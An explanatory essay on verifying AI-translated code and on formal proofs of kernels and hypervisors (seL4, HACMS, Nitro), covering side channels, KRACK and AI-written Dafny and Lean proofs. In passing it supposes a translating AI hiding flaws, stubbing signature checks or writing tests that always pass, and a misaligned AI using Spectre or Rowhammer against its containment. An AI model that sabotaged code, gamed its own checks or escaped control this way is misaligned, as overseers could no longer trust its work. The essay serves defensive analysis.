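Reboot's results on unseen tests are a clear reason not to judge a translation by the tests that guided it. The agents keep changing the code until it passes those tests, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the code works on other inputs.

A large independent comparison is better evidence. Suppose the two versions behave differently on a fraction q of all inputs. The chance that n randomly chosen inputs show no difference is

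(1−q)^n ≈ e^(−qn).

This falls to 5% when qn is about 3. If the versions agree on 30 million GIFs, Google can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than one GIF in 10 million. But this applies only to GIFs like the ones it tested, and an attacker will make unusual ones.

Random inputs also tend to miss rare conditions. If the versions differ only when four particular bytes have one exact value, each random input has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of exposing the difference, and 200 million inputs have only about a 4.5% chance. Real fuzzers do better because they keep inputs that reach new parts of the program and vary them further, but even six days of fuzzing cannot prove that two programs are equivalent.

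Defenders want a translation that does not reproduce the C program's memory errors. Writing past the end of a buffer is undefined behaviour in C, so there is no correct result to copy. The TRACTOR tests therefore check only inputs for which C defines the result. Wang and colleagues examined the dangerous inputs separately by putting 20 past vulnerabilities back into mujs and translating it with Reboot. The buffer overflows and use-after-free errors were gone from the Rust version.

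The Brotli flaw shows the same effect in real-world software. According to IBTimes UK, the library treats malformed data as incomplete and keeps adding bytes to an eight-byte buffer after it is full. In the C library, this can let an attacker take over the program. Go versions of Brotli also have the flaw, but their bounds checks prevent the overwrite, so an attacker can only crash them.

A faithful translation preserves ordinary logic errors, such as the web shop's missing permission check. Differential fuzzing would not detect them, because both versions would behave the same way.

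A translation can also add new logic errors. The faulty comparison in libgit2 only caused a crash, but the same mistake in a permission check might grant access to the wrong person or deny it to everyone. Stubs could be worse, because if a model replaced the function that verifies a digital signature with one that always reports success, the program would still compile and pass ordinary tests that use valid signatures. Tests would be even less likely to catch flaws that a translating AI hid on purpose.

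Old code has such errors too, so a translation should be judged by whether it removes more flaws than it adds. Suppose a C program has ten hidden vulnerabilities, seven of them memory errors. A translation that removes those seven and introduces three logic errors leaves six, and an attacker is less likely to gain control of the whole program through any of them. If it introduces eight, the new version has eleven vulnerabilities, and they may also be more severe. Nobody has yet measured this balance for a large AI translation after years of use.

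Better tests can make a correct translation more likely. In another experiment, Arvinte and Cornelius had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview write equivalence tests for 68 C libraries from the TRACTOR set. On average, the tests covered 88% of the branches, the points where a program can take one path or another. For half of the libraries, the tests cost no more than $4.20 per library. IDEAS's translations were no worse when it used these tests as feedback than when it used tests written by experts. However, the method has only been tried on libraries of up to 3,500 lines, and a test can run a branch without detecting a wrong result. Arvinte and Cornelius also warn that a model asked to check its own translations may write tests that always pass.

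Equivalence checking goes further than testing by turning the old and new versions of a function into logical formulas and having a solver search for an input that makes their results differ. For the swap function, the solver could find the case where `i` equals `j` even if nobody had thought to test it. If it proves that no such input exists, the versions agree on every input the formulas cover. Loops and complicated data structures make the search much harder. Dehghan and colleagues note that formal methods can check parts of a program but are hard to apply to whole repositories. They therefore prove that Rustine's replacement of moving pointers with counters preserves a program's behaviour, provided its pointers stay within bounds, and test the rest.

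Developers can reasonably start with small parsers and decoders, as Google did. These handle untrusted input, so memory errors in them are dangerous, and developers can easily run the C and Rust versions on millions of files and compare the results. Translating encryption or login code requires more caution, because it could introduce a logic error as harmful as the memory errors it removes.

### Code that cannot become safe Rust

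Some C code has to control hardware directly or use instructions specific to one processor. Arvinte and Cornelius point out that such code cannot be translated entirely into safe Rust, and they recommend hardware protection such as memory tagging as an additional layer. Some small devices also lack support for Rust's standard library or have no Rust compiler. Their owners cannot use a translation, however cheap, until someone builds the missing tools or replaces the hardware.

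## What does a proof about a kernel guarantee, and what does it leave out?

The operating system's kernel contains much of the code that controls hardware directly. The processor runs the kernel in its most privileged mode, with access to all memory and every device. Other programs run in a restricted mode and must go through the kernel to open a file, send data or get more memory. The kernel checks each request before carrying it out.

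An attacker who takes over the kernel gets past every protection that relies on it. Even if a messaging app is written entirely in safe Rust, the attacker can read its messages from memory. They can also remove a sandbox's limits or hide their programs from monitoring software on the same machine. Calif's Mac exploit worked by corrupting the kernel's memory.

Linux has about 40 million lines of code, far too many for anyone to have proved it correct. A *microkernel* contains only the functions that need full privileges, and leaves device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. The seL4 microkernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which corresponds directly to machine instructions. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed to be the first machine-checked proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does what its specification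 says.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

The proof connects three descriptions of seL4. The *abstract specification* defines what each operation does but not how. For example, it lets the kernel run any ready thread next, or an idle thread that does nothing.

The *executable specification* adds how the kernel chooses a thread. Each thread has a priority, and the kernel searches from the highest priority down and runs the first ready thread it finds. The third description is the C code, which stores the waiting threads in linked lists and updates those lists through pointers.

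Klein and colleagues first wrote the middle description as a working prototype in Haskell, a high-level programming language, so they could run it on simulated hardware. A tool then translated it into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Programmers rewrote the kernel by hand in C, because the software that Haskell programs need to run is much bigger than seL4 and would also have needed a proof.

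### What refinement means

A concrete system *refines* an abstract one if everything the concrete system can do is something the abstract one allows. To prove this, Klein and colleagues used a technique called forward simulation. It requires a relation R that links each concrete state s to an abstract state σ. R has to hold at the start, and each step has to preserve it:

if R(σ, s) holds and the concrete system can go from s to s′, then the abstract system can go from σ to some σ′ such that R(σ′, s′) holds.

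If both conditions are met, R holds after any number of steps, so every run of the concrete system stays within the behaviour the specification allows.

Consider a small program that hands out identity numbers. Its abstract specification keeps a set U of the numbers in use, and has one operation:

take: return any number that is not in U, and add it to U.

The C version stores no set, only a counter:

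```c
uint8_t next = 0;
uint8_t take(void) { return next++; }   // return next, then add one
```

R can be the statement "every number in U is smaller than `next`". At the start U is empty, so R holds. If R holds before a call, the function returns a number that cannot be in U, because everything in U is smaller, and the specification allows that result. Afterwards U also contains the returned number, and `next` is one larger, so R should hold again.

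It does for the first 255 calls. But a `uint8_t` can only store values from 0 to 255. The 256th call returns 255, and `next` wraps around to 0 while U is full of numbers. R no longer holds, so the proof cannot be completed. The 257th call returns 0 a second time. A test with 200 calls would not have revealed the bug. The programmer can fix the function by making it report an error when the numbers run out, and the specification then has to allow that error.

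A finished proof would not show that the specification itself is adequate. The specification accepts any unused number, so a counter that returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. If a website used these numbers as login codes, anyone could guess the next visitor's code. The specification should have required numbers that outsiders can't predict.

### What the seL4 proof established and what it cost

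Klein and colleagues proved that seL4's executable specification refines its abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. They placed no limits on what user programs do in their model, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, no request from a program can crash seL4, send it into an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

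The kernel is therefore free of memory errors, although it is written in C. A safe language could have guaranteed only part of this. To complete the proof, the researchers had to establish more than 150 *invariants*, facts that remain true whatever the kernel does. Some resemble the rules of a safe language, such as the rule that a reference always points to an object of the expected type. The hardest were specific to seL4, for example the conditions under which the kernel can delete an object without leaving a reference to it anywhere in the system.

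| Description | Size | Proof that it refines the description above |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | – |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines | 110,000 lines |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 55,000 lines |

Including its libraries, the proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and nine on tools and methods that others could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take about six person-years.

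The verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 that students' projects and a port to another type of processor had revealed before it began in earnest. Most were simple slips, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one place the code compared a value with zero to check whether any device needed attention, but the hardware uses 255 to mean that none does.

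Changes to the kernel also require changes to the proof. One new system call took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another feature affected less than 5% of the code but disturbed many invariants, and it cost about a year of one person's work. Vendors who add features every month would find this hard to sustain. The costs also seem to rise faster than the size of the program. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates, from limited data, that the effort grows with the square of the code's length:

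effort ≈ P·(n/L)²,

where P is the effort for a reference project of L lines and n is the length of the new program. If seL4 takes eight person-years for 10,000 lines, Linux would take about 128 million. Nobody should rely on such a long extrapolation, but it explains why people have so far verified kernels with thousands of lines and not millions. AI systems that write proofs may lower these costs.

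### Proofs about security and about the compiled program

Functional correctness does not directly show that seL4 keeps programs apart, because the specification might allow something its designers overlooked. The researchers therefore also proved security properties of the specification, and used refinement to show that these properties hold for the C code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) brings these later results together.

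One is *integrity*, which means that a program can change only the data it has permission to change. Another is confidentiality, in the form of a property called *noninterference*. Imagine running the whole system twice, with everything the same except a secret that belongs to program A. If program B observes exactly the same things in both runs, it cannot have learned anything about the secret. In symbols, where s ≈ t means that B cannot tell state s from state t,

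if s ≈ t, then step(s) ≈ step(t).

The proof applies when the kernel is configured to separate the programs. If an administrator gives B permission to read A's memory, the kernel correctly lets B read it.

A third result concerns the compiler, which the 2009 proof had assumed to be correct. The researchers proved, largely automatically, that the compiled machine code does what the C code specifies. An error or back door in the compiler could therefore no longer undermine the kernel unnoticed.

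By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, and the team had kept them up to date through almost a decade of changes to the kernel. The proofs still assumed that the hardware, the hand-written assembly code, the code that starts the kernel and the management of the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) worked correctly. They also covered only certain Arm processors and a single core, although most servers and phones have several cores. A multicore version of seL4 exists, but it has no complete proof because reasoning about parallel code is much harder.

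### HACMS and its red team

A proof about a kernel guarantees little about a whole vehicle or computer. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ended in 2017, tested how far formal methods could protect complete systems. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a red team of professional attackers tried to break into several vehicles' software before and after engineers rebuilt it.

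The first attack on a commercial quadcopter was easy. The red team connected to it in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves.

The engineers then replaced most of the software. They wrote much of the flight-control and communication code in Ivory, a new language that produces memory-safe C, and ran it on a small operating system called eChronos. Altogether the new quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of what the programme called high-assurance code. That does not mean that every line had a proof like seL4's. The engineers proved three properties of the system:

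- the software is memory-safe
- it discards any message that is malformed or that does not carry valid credentials
- every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually has its effect on the motors.

None of these shows that the flight controller steers correctly in every situation. Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, says in an interview that parts of the software were proved functionally correct and that certain kinds of bug were absent.

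The red team had another six weeks to disrupt the quadcopter over its radio link, and failed. According to Cofer (2018), the team could study all the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries. The rules excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

DARPA moved on to the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. seL4 separated its essential software from the rest. The red team started with control of one less important part of the onboard computer, as if it had already broken in, but could not reach the flight controls from there. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, compares the method to strengthening an existing building against earthquakes, because much of the old software can stay in use. In 2021 DARPA let visitors to the DEF CON hacker convention attack the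 quadcopter, and Air Force Magazine reports that none took it over.

### Did HACMS eliminate exploitable bugs?

In *flexHEG*, a talk about secure hardware, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, says the HACMS programme showed that software can be "completely free of exploitable bugs". He makes exceptions for supply-chain attacks and for physical or electromagnetic attacks on the hardware. Within software, he expects the defender to win in the end, however capable the attacker becomes.

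The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more cautious. It credits the engineers with an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but also states that vulnerabilities remained when the programme ended. Some of the flaws the team found over the years were outside the programme's scope, so those that remained may not all have been software bugs of the kind davidad means. Even so, the report does not support a claim that the finished vehicles had no such bugs.

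It also mentions a replay attack, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again later. The second proved property would not necessarily stop this, because the recorded message is well formed and carries valid credentials. The specification would have to define whether the quadcopter should obey the same command twice.

The failed attacks are good evidence that the new software was much harder to break into, especially since the same team had easily broken into the original. But they don't show that it had no flaws, and a misaligned AI could search for much longer than six weeks and find a bug that the red team missed. The proofs do rule out flaws, but only for the properties and components they cover. Davidad's claim about what is possible is better supported, because seL4 shows that a small program can have no implementation errors, relative to its specification and assumptions.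 Extending this to a useful computer would take a great deal of work. Davidad gives the example of adding drivers for Nvidia's chips to seL4 and verifying them.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon now uses a verified component in its commercial data centres. It uses Firecracker as the virtual machine monitor, or *hypervisor*, for only some of its services. For others it uses the Nitro Hypervisor, which was never designed for verification and contains device drivers and business logic as well as the code that isolates customers from one another.

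Amazon's engineers moved the code that keeps virtual machines separate into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the rest of the hypervisor still determines which virtual machines to start and how much memory each one gets. But it no longer has its former privileges, so any operation that touches a customer's data must go through the engine, which checks each request. A mistake in the rest of the hypervisor might still stop a customer's virtual machine from running, but should not let anyone read that machine's memory.

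The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust and gave each verified operation a contract, which describes the states in which a caller may use the operation and the state the operation must leave behind. For example, if a virtual processor that is already running requests to be switched on, the engine must return the error "already on" and change nothing else. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, up from the 260,000 reported by Mulligan (2025) in *Nitro Isolation Engine* when Amazon announced the project. The proofs cover functional correctness, memory safety, the absence of run-time errors, and the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine. The confidentiality proof uses a version of noninterference that allows a few specified kinds of information to leave a virtual machine.

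The proofs do not yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan wrote in December 2025 that it behaves as specified "for all operations". Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, from 2026, when the engine became generally available on computers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, is more precise and limits the coverage to the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues add power management and some error handling. They list the management of attached devices and of interrupts (signals from devices that need attention) among the parts still to be covered, so an attacker who studies these accounts will know where to look first.

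All the results assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. So far only Amazon has assessed the work, although Saidi says it plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Even with these gaps, the engine matters more for ordinary defenders than a research helicopter does, because it is always on for customers who rent these machines and they don't have to verify, configure or install anything to benefit.

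### Why a proof can exclude attacks that nobody has thought of

A defender who blocks attacks one by one needs a list of them, and a capable AI attacker may use methods that are not on it. In 2026 Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist who works on formal verification, argued that a proof makes the list unnecessary. In his view, almost any specification that forbids something also rules out *code injection*, where an attacker gets a system to run a program of their choice.

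Let S be the set of behaviours that a specification allows, and let b be some behaviour outside S that a program running on the system could produce. A proof of correctness establishes that

every possible run of the system, on every possible input, has a behaviour in S.

If some input let an attacker run any program inside the system, the attacker could choose one that produces b. But b is outside S, so this would contradict the theorem, and therefore no such input exists.

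Chlipala gives the example of an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might require only that its answers are positive. This is a weak requirement, since a service that always answered 7 would meet it. But an attacker who could inject code could make the service answer 0, so a proof that the answers are always positive rules out every form of code injection, whether through a buffer overflow, a dangling pointer or a technique that nobody has invented yet. The proof also rules out code injection for other purposes, such as stealing passwords, because an attacker who could inject code for those purposes could also inject code that answers 0.

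The argument is valid, but it applies only to flaws that give the attacker enough freedom to produce b. A smaller flaw, such as one that only lets them change the name on an account, may not violate the specification. For example, the specification for the web shop with no permission check could require it to return the invoice whose number the visitor enters. A shop proved to meet that specification would keep out injected code, but every visitor could still read everybody's invoices.

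The proof also has to cover the whole system. Suppose the adding service is verified but relies on an unverified library to receive network messages. The proof then guarantees that the service behaves correctly only if the library does. If an attacker injects code through the library, the guarantee no longer holds. The same is true of a verified program on an unverified kernel. seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine limit this problem by keeping unverified programs in separate compartments, so code injected into one should stay there.

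Finally, the model in the proof has to match the machine, because "every possible run" means every run in the mathematical model. If the processor can do something the model leaves out, an attacker may be able to cause a run that the theorem doesn't cover. Chlipala accepts that people sometimes forget to model a whole dimension of behaviour, such as how long a program takes, which can leak secrets. He also limits his argument for systems with learned components, because nobody can yet prove in advance that a neural network will not do something surprising.

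### Bugs in the unverified surroundings

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that store data on several computers and keep the copies consistent. Each had a machine-checked proof, but the study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

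No bugs were found in the verified protocols themselves. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the outside world by sending network messages and writing to the disk. The proofs assumed this layer behaved in ways it didn't. In Verdi, for example, the code that packed users' requests into messages let an outsider include extra commands in a specially written request, and the verified part then executed those commands correctly. The proof was valid, but it didn't rule out this attack because it covered only part of the system.

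A few of the bugs were in the specifications. Others were in the tools that ran the proofs, which could report success after the checker had failed. These tools are also part of the trusted computing base, but a developer who knows about such an error can fix the tool and rerun the proof.

These results are partly encouraging, because if the verified code really is free of bugs, testers can concentrate on a much smaller amount of code around it. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for that surrounding code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

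### A gap in the specification: the KRACK attack

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Researchers proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side be sure of the other's identity. In 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Vanhoef and Piessens, described an attack, now known as KRACK, in which someone within radio range could decrypt traffic anyway.

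The third message signals the phone to start using the key, and the phone confirms this with the fourth. If the attacker blocks the fourth message, the access point receives no confirmation and sends the third again. Affected phones then reinstalled the same key and reset the counter that numbers their packets.

That counter is essential for the encryption. The phone uses the key and the packet's number to generate a stream of bits k, and combines it with the message m by the exclusive-or operation, written ⊕. If the numbers repeat, so does k, and two different messages go out as

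c₁ = m₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = m₂ ⊕ k.

The attacker can combine the two, and k cancels out:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

Anyone who can guess m₁, perhaps because it is a standard greeting between two programs, can then calculate m₂. The attacker never learns the key, so both proved properties remain true. The specification lacked a rule that a device must not install the same key twice. The flaw was in the Wi-Fi standard itself, so programmers who followed the standard built it into their products, and using a memory-safe language would not have prevented it.

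Specifications also contain plainer mistakes. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten errors in the specifications of real verified libraries, one of them an Amazon encryption library. A proof cannot detect such an error, because the code agrees with the faulty specification. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could accuse them of proving that the kernel has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They reply that seL4's abstract specification is only a third as long as the C code and uses simpler concepts, so it is easier to check. That makes errors less likely, but people still have to think of the right requirement. For 12 years, nobody publicly pointed out the missing rule about Wi-Fi keys.

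### Hardware that does not behave like the model

Spectre, which researchers made public in 2018, is a speculative-execution attack. The following C code checks an index before using it, just as safe Rust does automatically:

```c
if (i < length)
    x = table[list[i] * 512];
```

Fetching `length` from memory may take a while, so the processor predicts that the check will succeed and carries on. If an attacker has supplied an index that is too large, the processor briefly reads a secret value from beyond the end of `list` and uses it to select which part of `table` to load. When `length` arrives, the check fails and the processor discards `x`, but that part of `table` stays in the cache. The attacker can then work out the secret by measuring which part of `table` loads fastest.

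In the usual mathematical model of a processor, none of this happens. The check fails and the program skips the second line, so a proof that the program never reads beyond `list` is correct for the model but does not rule out the attack. seL4's confidentiality proof has the same limit, because its model of what a program can observe does not include time. Amazon addresses the problem by separating customers on the hardware instead of by proof. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, different customers' virtual machines never share a processor core's closest caches, so one customer cannot measure what another has left there. This does not protect two programs inside the same virtual machine from each other.

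Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows. A program that reads the same rows many thousands of times in quick succession can flip bits in the row next to them, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2015, Google researchers used it to take over a Linux kernel from an ordinary program. They flipped bits in the tables that record which memory each program may use, until their program gained access to those tables and could rewrite them.

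Every proof about seL4 assumes that memory keeps its contents until a program writes to it. An attacker who can flip bits in the kernel's tables breaks that assumption and can undo the separation between programs without exploiting a software bug. Manufacturers have added circuits that sooner refresh memory rows at risk of bit flips, but researchers have repeatedly found patterns of reads that get around them.

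An attacker can exploit flaws in hardware without being near the machine, although Davidad's exception for physical and electromagnetic attacks might suggest otherwise. Spectre and Rowhammer need only a program that runs on the machine, and researchers have demonstrated versions of both that run as JavaScript in a web page. A misaligned AI with no physical access to a data centre could therefore use them. They are harder to exploit than most software bugs, because they depend on the exact processor or memory chip and often leak or change only a few bits at a time. But defenders need better chips, a separate machine for each sensitive task, or a proof based on a more detailed model of the hardware, because proving more software correct doesn't remove these attacks. Processor manufacturers keep secret many of the details that such a model would require.

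## Can AI make proofs cheap, and must the AI be trusted?

Proofs protect only a few small components today, mainly because they need so much expert labour. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write them. He argues that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and that users bear much of the cost of bugs. He predicts that AI will change this within a few years and bring formal verification into ordinary software development. He also expects the need for verification to grow, because he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review all of it.

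### Why a wrong proof does little harm

Language models make mistakes, and in most kinds of work a person has to catch them. A proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean catches mistakes in proofs automatically. Its checker, a fairly small program, rejects a proof if any step does not follow, and the model can then read the error message and try again. *DafnyBench* (2024), an early set of test problems, points out that nobody has to verify the model itself, because it can keep trying until its output passes.

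Tests give much less protection against repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt at a program is correct with probability p, and the check wrongly accepts an incorrect attempt with probability f. If the model keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted program is wrong is

(1−p)·f / (p + (1−p)·f).

If a set of tests misses 1% of wrong programs and the model is right 14% of the time, about 6% of the accepted programs are wrong. On a harder task, where the model is right once in a thousand attempts, 91% of them are wrong, because so many bad attempts come before the first good one. For a proof checker without bugs, the miss rate f is 0. More attempts then take only time and money, and any program that passes meets its specification. In *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, Congdon (2025) compares unit tests to experiments because they can only show that the code works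 under the conditions someone tried.

### A short verified function

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny function finds the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
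  while k < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= k <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && a[i] == m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The lines that begin with `requires` and `ensures` are the specification. If the list is not empty, no element may be larger than the result, and the result must be one of the elements. A model would write the rest, including the three `invariant` lines, which are proof hints and have no effect when the program runs.

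Dafny needs the hints because a loop can run any number of times. It checks that the invariants hold before the first pass and that each pass preserves them. When the loop ends, `k` equals the length of the list, so the last two invariants become the two `ensures` lines. Dafny turns each check into a logical formula and has an automatic solver search for a counterexample. It also proves that every index lies within the list, so the program cannot read past the end.

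If the model leaves out the last invariant, Dafny rejects the function even though the code is correct. The error message shows which `ensures` line Dafny could not prove, so the model can see what to add. Verus works in a similar way for Rust. In Lean, the author usually has to write out more of the proof.

### Results on short programs

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can write both the code and the proof from a formal specification alone. They call this *vericoding*, in contrast to "vibe coding" from a description in ordinary language. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. On most tasks, a model had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

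| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

The abstract gives only the figures in the right-hand column, which are higher than any single model achieved. Most of the tasks also need fewer than 100 lines of code. Bursuc and colleagues think Verus was harder than Dafny partly because Verus uses Rust's fixed-size numbers, so a proof has to rule out overflow. They suspect the models' experience with Lean came mostly from mathematics.

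They also report a rise from 68% to 96% on DafnyBench in little more than a year. The 96% is again a combined result, and the best single model reached 89%. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that DafnyBench tasks only require a model to restore missing hints in an existing program. On classical algorithms, which are harder, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43% in Dafny and 12% in both Verus and Lean, according to *AlgoVeri* (2026).

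*VeriContest* (2026) took about a thousand problems from programming competitions and tested each part of the work separately. GPT-5.5 did best, with these success rates at the first attempt:

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Write the code from a description | 92% |
| Write the specification from a description | 48% |
| Prove given code against a given specification | 14% |
| Do all three | 5% |

Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the Rust programs and their specifications into Lean. This produced 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. Half of the proofs took less than 3.4 minutes and cost less than $1.20. For a function that reverses the digits of a number, the model needed two minutes and three official checks. It found almost the same loop invariant as the benchmark's own proof, which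 it had not been shown.

The jump from 14% to 100% exaggerates how much the models improved. Claude Opus 5.5 could submit each proof up to 40 times and experiment with Lean in between, while GPT-5.5 had one attempt and no feedback. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten, so feedback from the verifier made a large difference. The model may have seen the Verus solutions in training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

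Proving all 1,007 programs cost $1,792, or $1.78 per program. A second run, in which a cheaper model tried every theorem first, had a recorded cost of $643. The researchers work for Asymptotic, which verifies code for customers. They say they do not yet know how well the results carry over to that work, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

### Repositories and a whole kernel

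Real software consists of many functions that depend on each other. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 repositories with fixed specifications and had them write both the code and the proofs within 90 minutes. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 repositories, and ten were not completed by any agent.

A repository had 63 specifications on average. If the best agent's failures had been random, its chance of completing one of that size would have been

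0.873^63 ≈ 0.0002.

It did far better because its failures were concentrated in a few repositories, where many specifications depended on an invariant the agent never found. Retrying each proof separately would not help much there. In five cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler but slower one. Defenders might welcome that trade in a login service, but less so in a video decoder.

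With expert guidance, agents have gone further. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, somewhat fewer than seL4, but it has a file system and runs on several processor cores. Its developers did not write it with verification in mind. The proof covers interrupts, sudden power failures and the code that starts the machine. It shows, among other things, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors.

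The work took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, that is about 0.03 person-days per line of code, not counting the cost of running the agents. Kleppmann estimates that seL4 took half a person-day per line. The proof has 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel, which would be miserable for people to maintain. When the researchers changed the kernel, an agent repaired the proof within several hours. For software that changes often, fast repairs could matter more than the effort needed for the first proof.

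The researchers designed the framework and many of the specifications themselves, and their prompts to the agents totalled about three times the length of their paper. The agents were good at proofs but poor at choosing what to reason about. For example, they described the file system in terms of individual disk blocks and got stuck until the researchers made them introduce files and directories.

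The verification exposed ten bugs in the kernel, one in a user program and two in the hardware model and its tools. One kernel bug could make the processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program. The theorem does not show that the system will ever respond. It also does not show that one program cannot learn another's secrets, which the later seL4 proofs do show.

Agents need less help when people have already divided the work into sensible steps. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports that an agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, the logic behind both RustBelt and the xv6 proof. The agent also proved 217 lemmas about Rust library components, such as locks and shared pointers, without expert help. Eight months earlier, the agent in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) had proved only 31% of its lemmas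 about programs, although those were different lemmas.

seL4's own proofs have been difficult for general models. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two reasoning models recognised a theorem from seL4 but misused a proof command that its developers rely on. The system in that paper instead has a specially trained model suggest one step at a time. Fixed rules repair the suggestion, and Isabelle runs it before the model continues.

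### Where the bugs in lean-zip were

By April 2026, ten AI agents had written and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems states that for any data x smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level,

decompress(compress(x)) = x.

A blogger then tried to break it, as described in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He removed the proofs and documentation so that the Claude agent he used wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but two bugs outside it.

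One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. An archive's header gives the size of the compressed data that follows. The program requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file, so a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed it.

The other bug was more serious. Compiled Lean programs depend on a *runtime*, a body of C and C++ code that handles tasks such as requesting memory. To store n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n, but on a 64-bit machine such sums start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. For the largest possible n, this gives

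24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 23 (mod 2⁶⁴).

The runtime therefore reserved about 23 bytes and let the program read a whole file into them. This is a buffer overflow, and another 156-byte archive triggered it. The flaw was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point, so it could have affected other verified programs.

The bugs were outside the proved code, as in the verified storage systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined. This is mostly good news for a defender, because the compression code itself withstood an attack that often breaks C libraries. But a user who read only the theorem would not have known about the runtime.

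### The specification as the new bottleneck

Kleppmann expects that once AI writes the proofs, the hard part will be deciding what to prove. In VeriContest, GPT-5.5 did better at specifications than at proofs, but a bad specification can go unnoticed, unlike a failed proof. For example, without the last `ensures` line of `Largest`, the verifier would also accept code that returned the largest number plus one. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

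lean-zip's theorem has a gap of this kind. It concerns data that lean-zip itself has compressed, but an attacker would send a file that no honest program produced. The theorem does not say what should happen then.

Specifications also tend to leave out speed. *AxDafny* (2026) presents a system that produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. Only six passed the competition's tests, while 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. The tests ran a Python version of the programs, which may explain part of the slowness. Still, an attacker can take a slow service offline by sending the inputs that need the most time.

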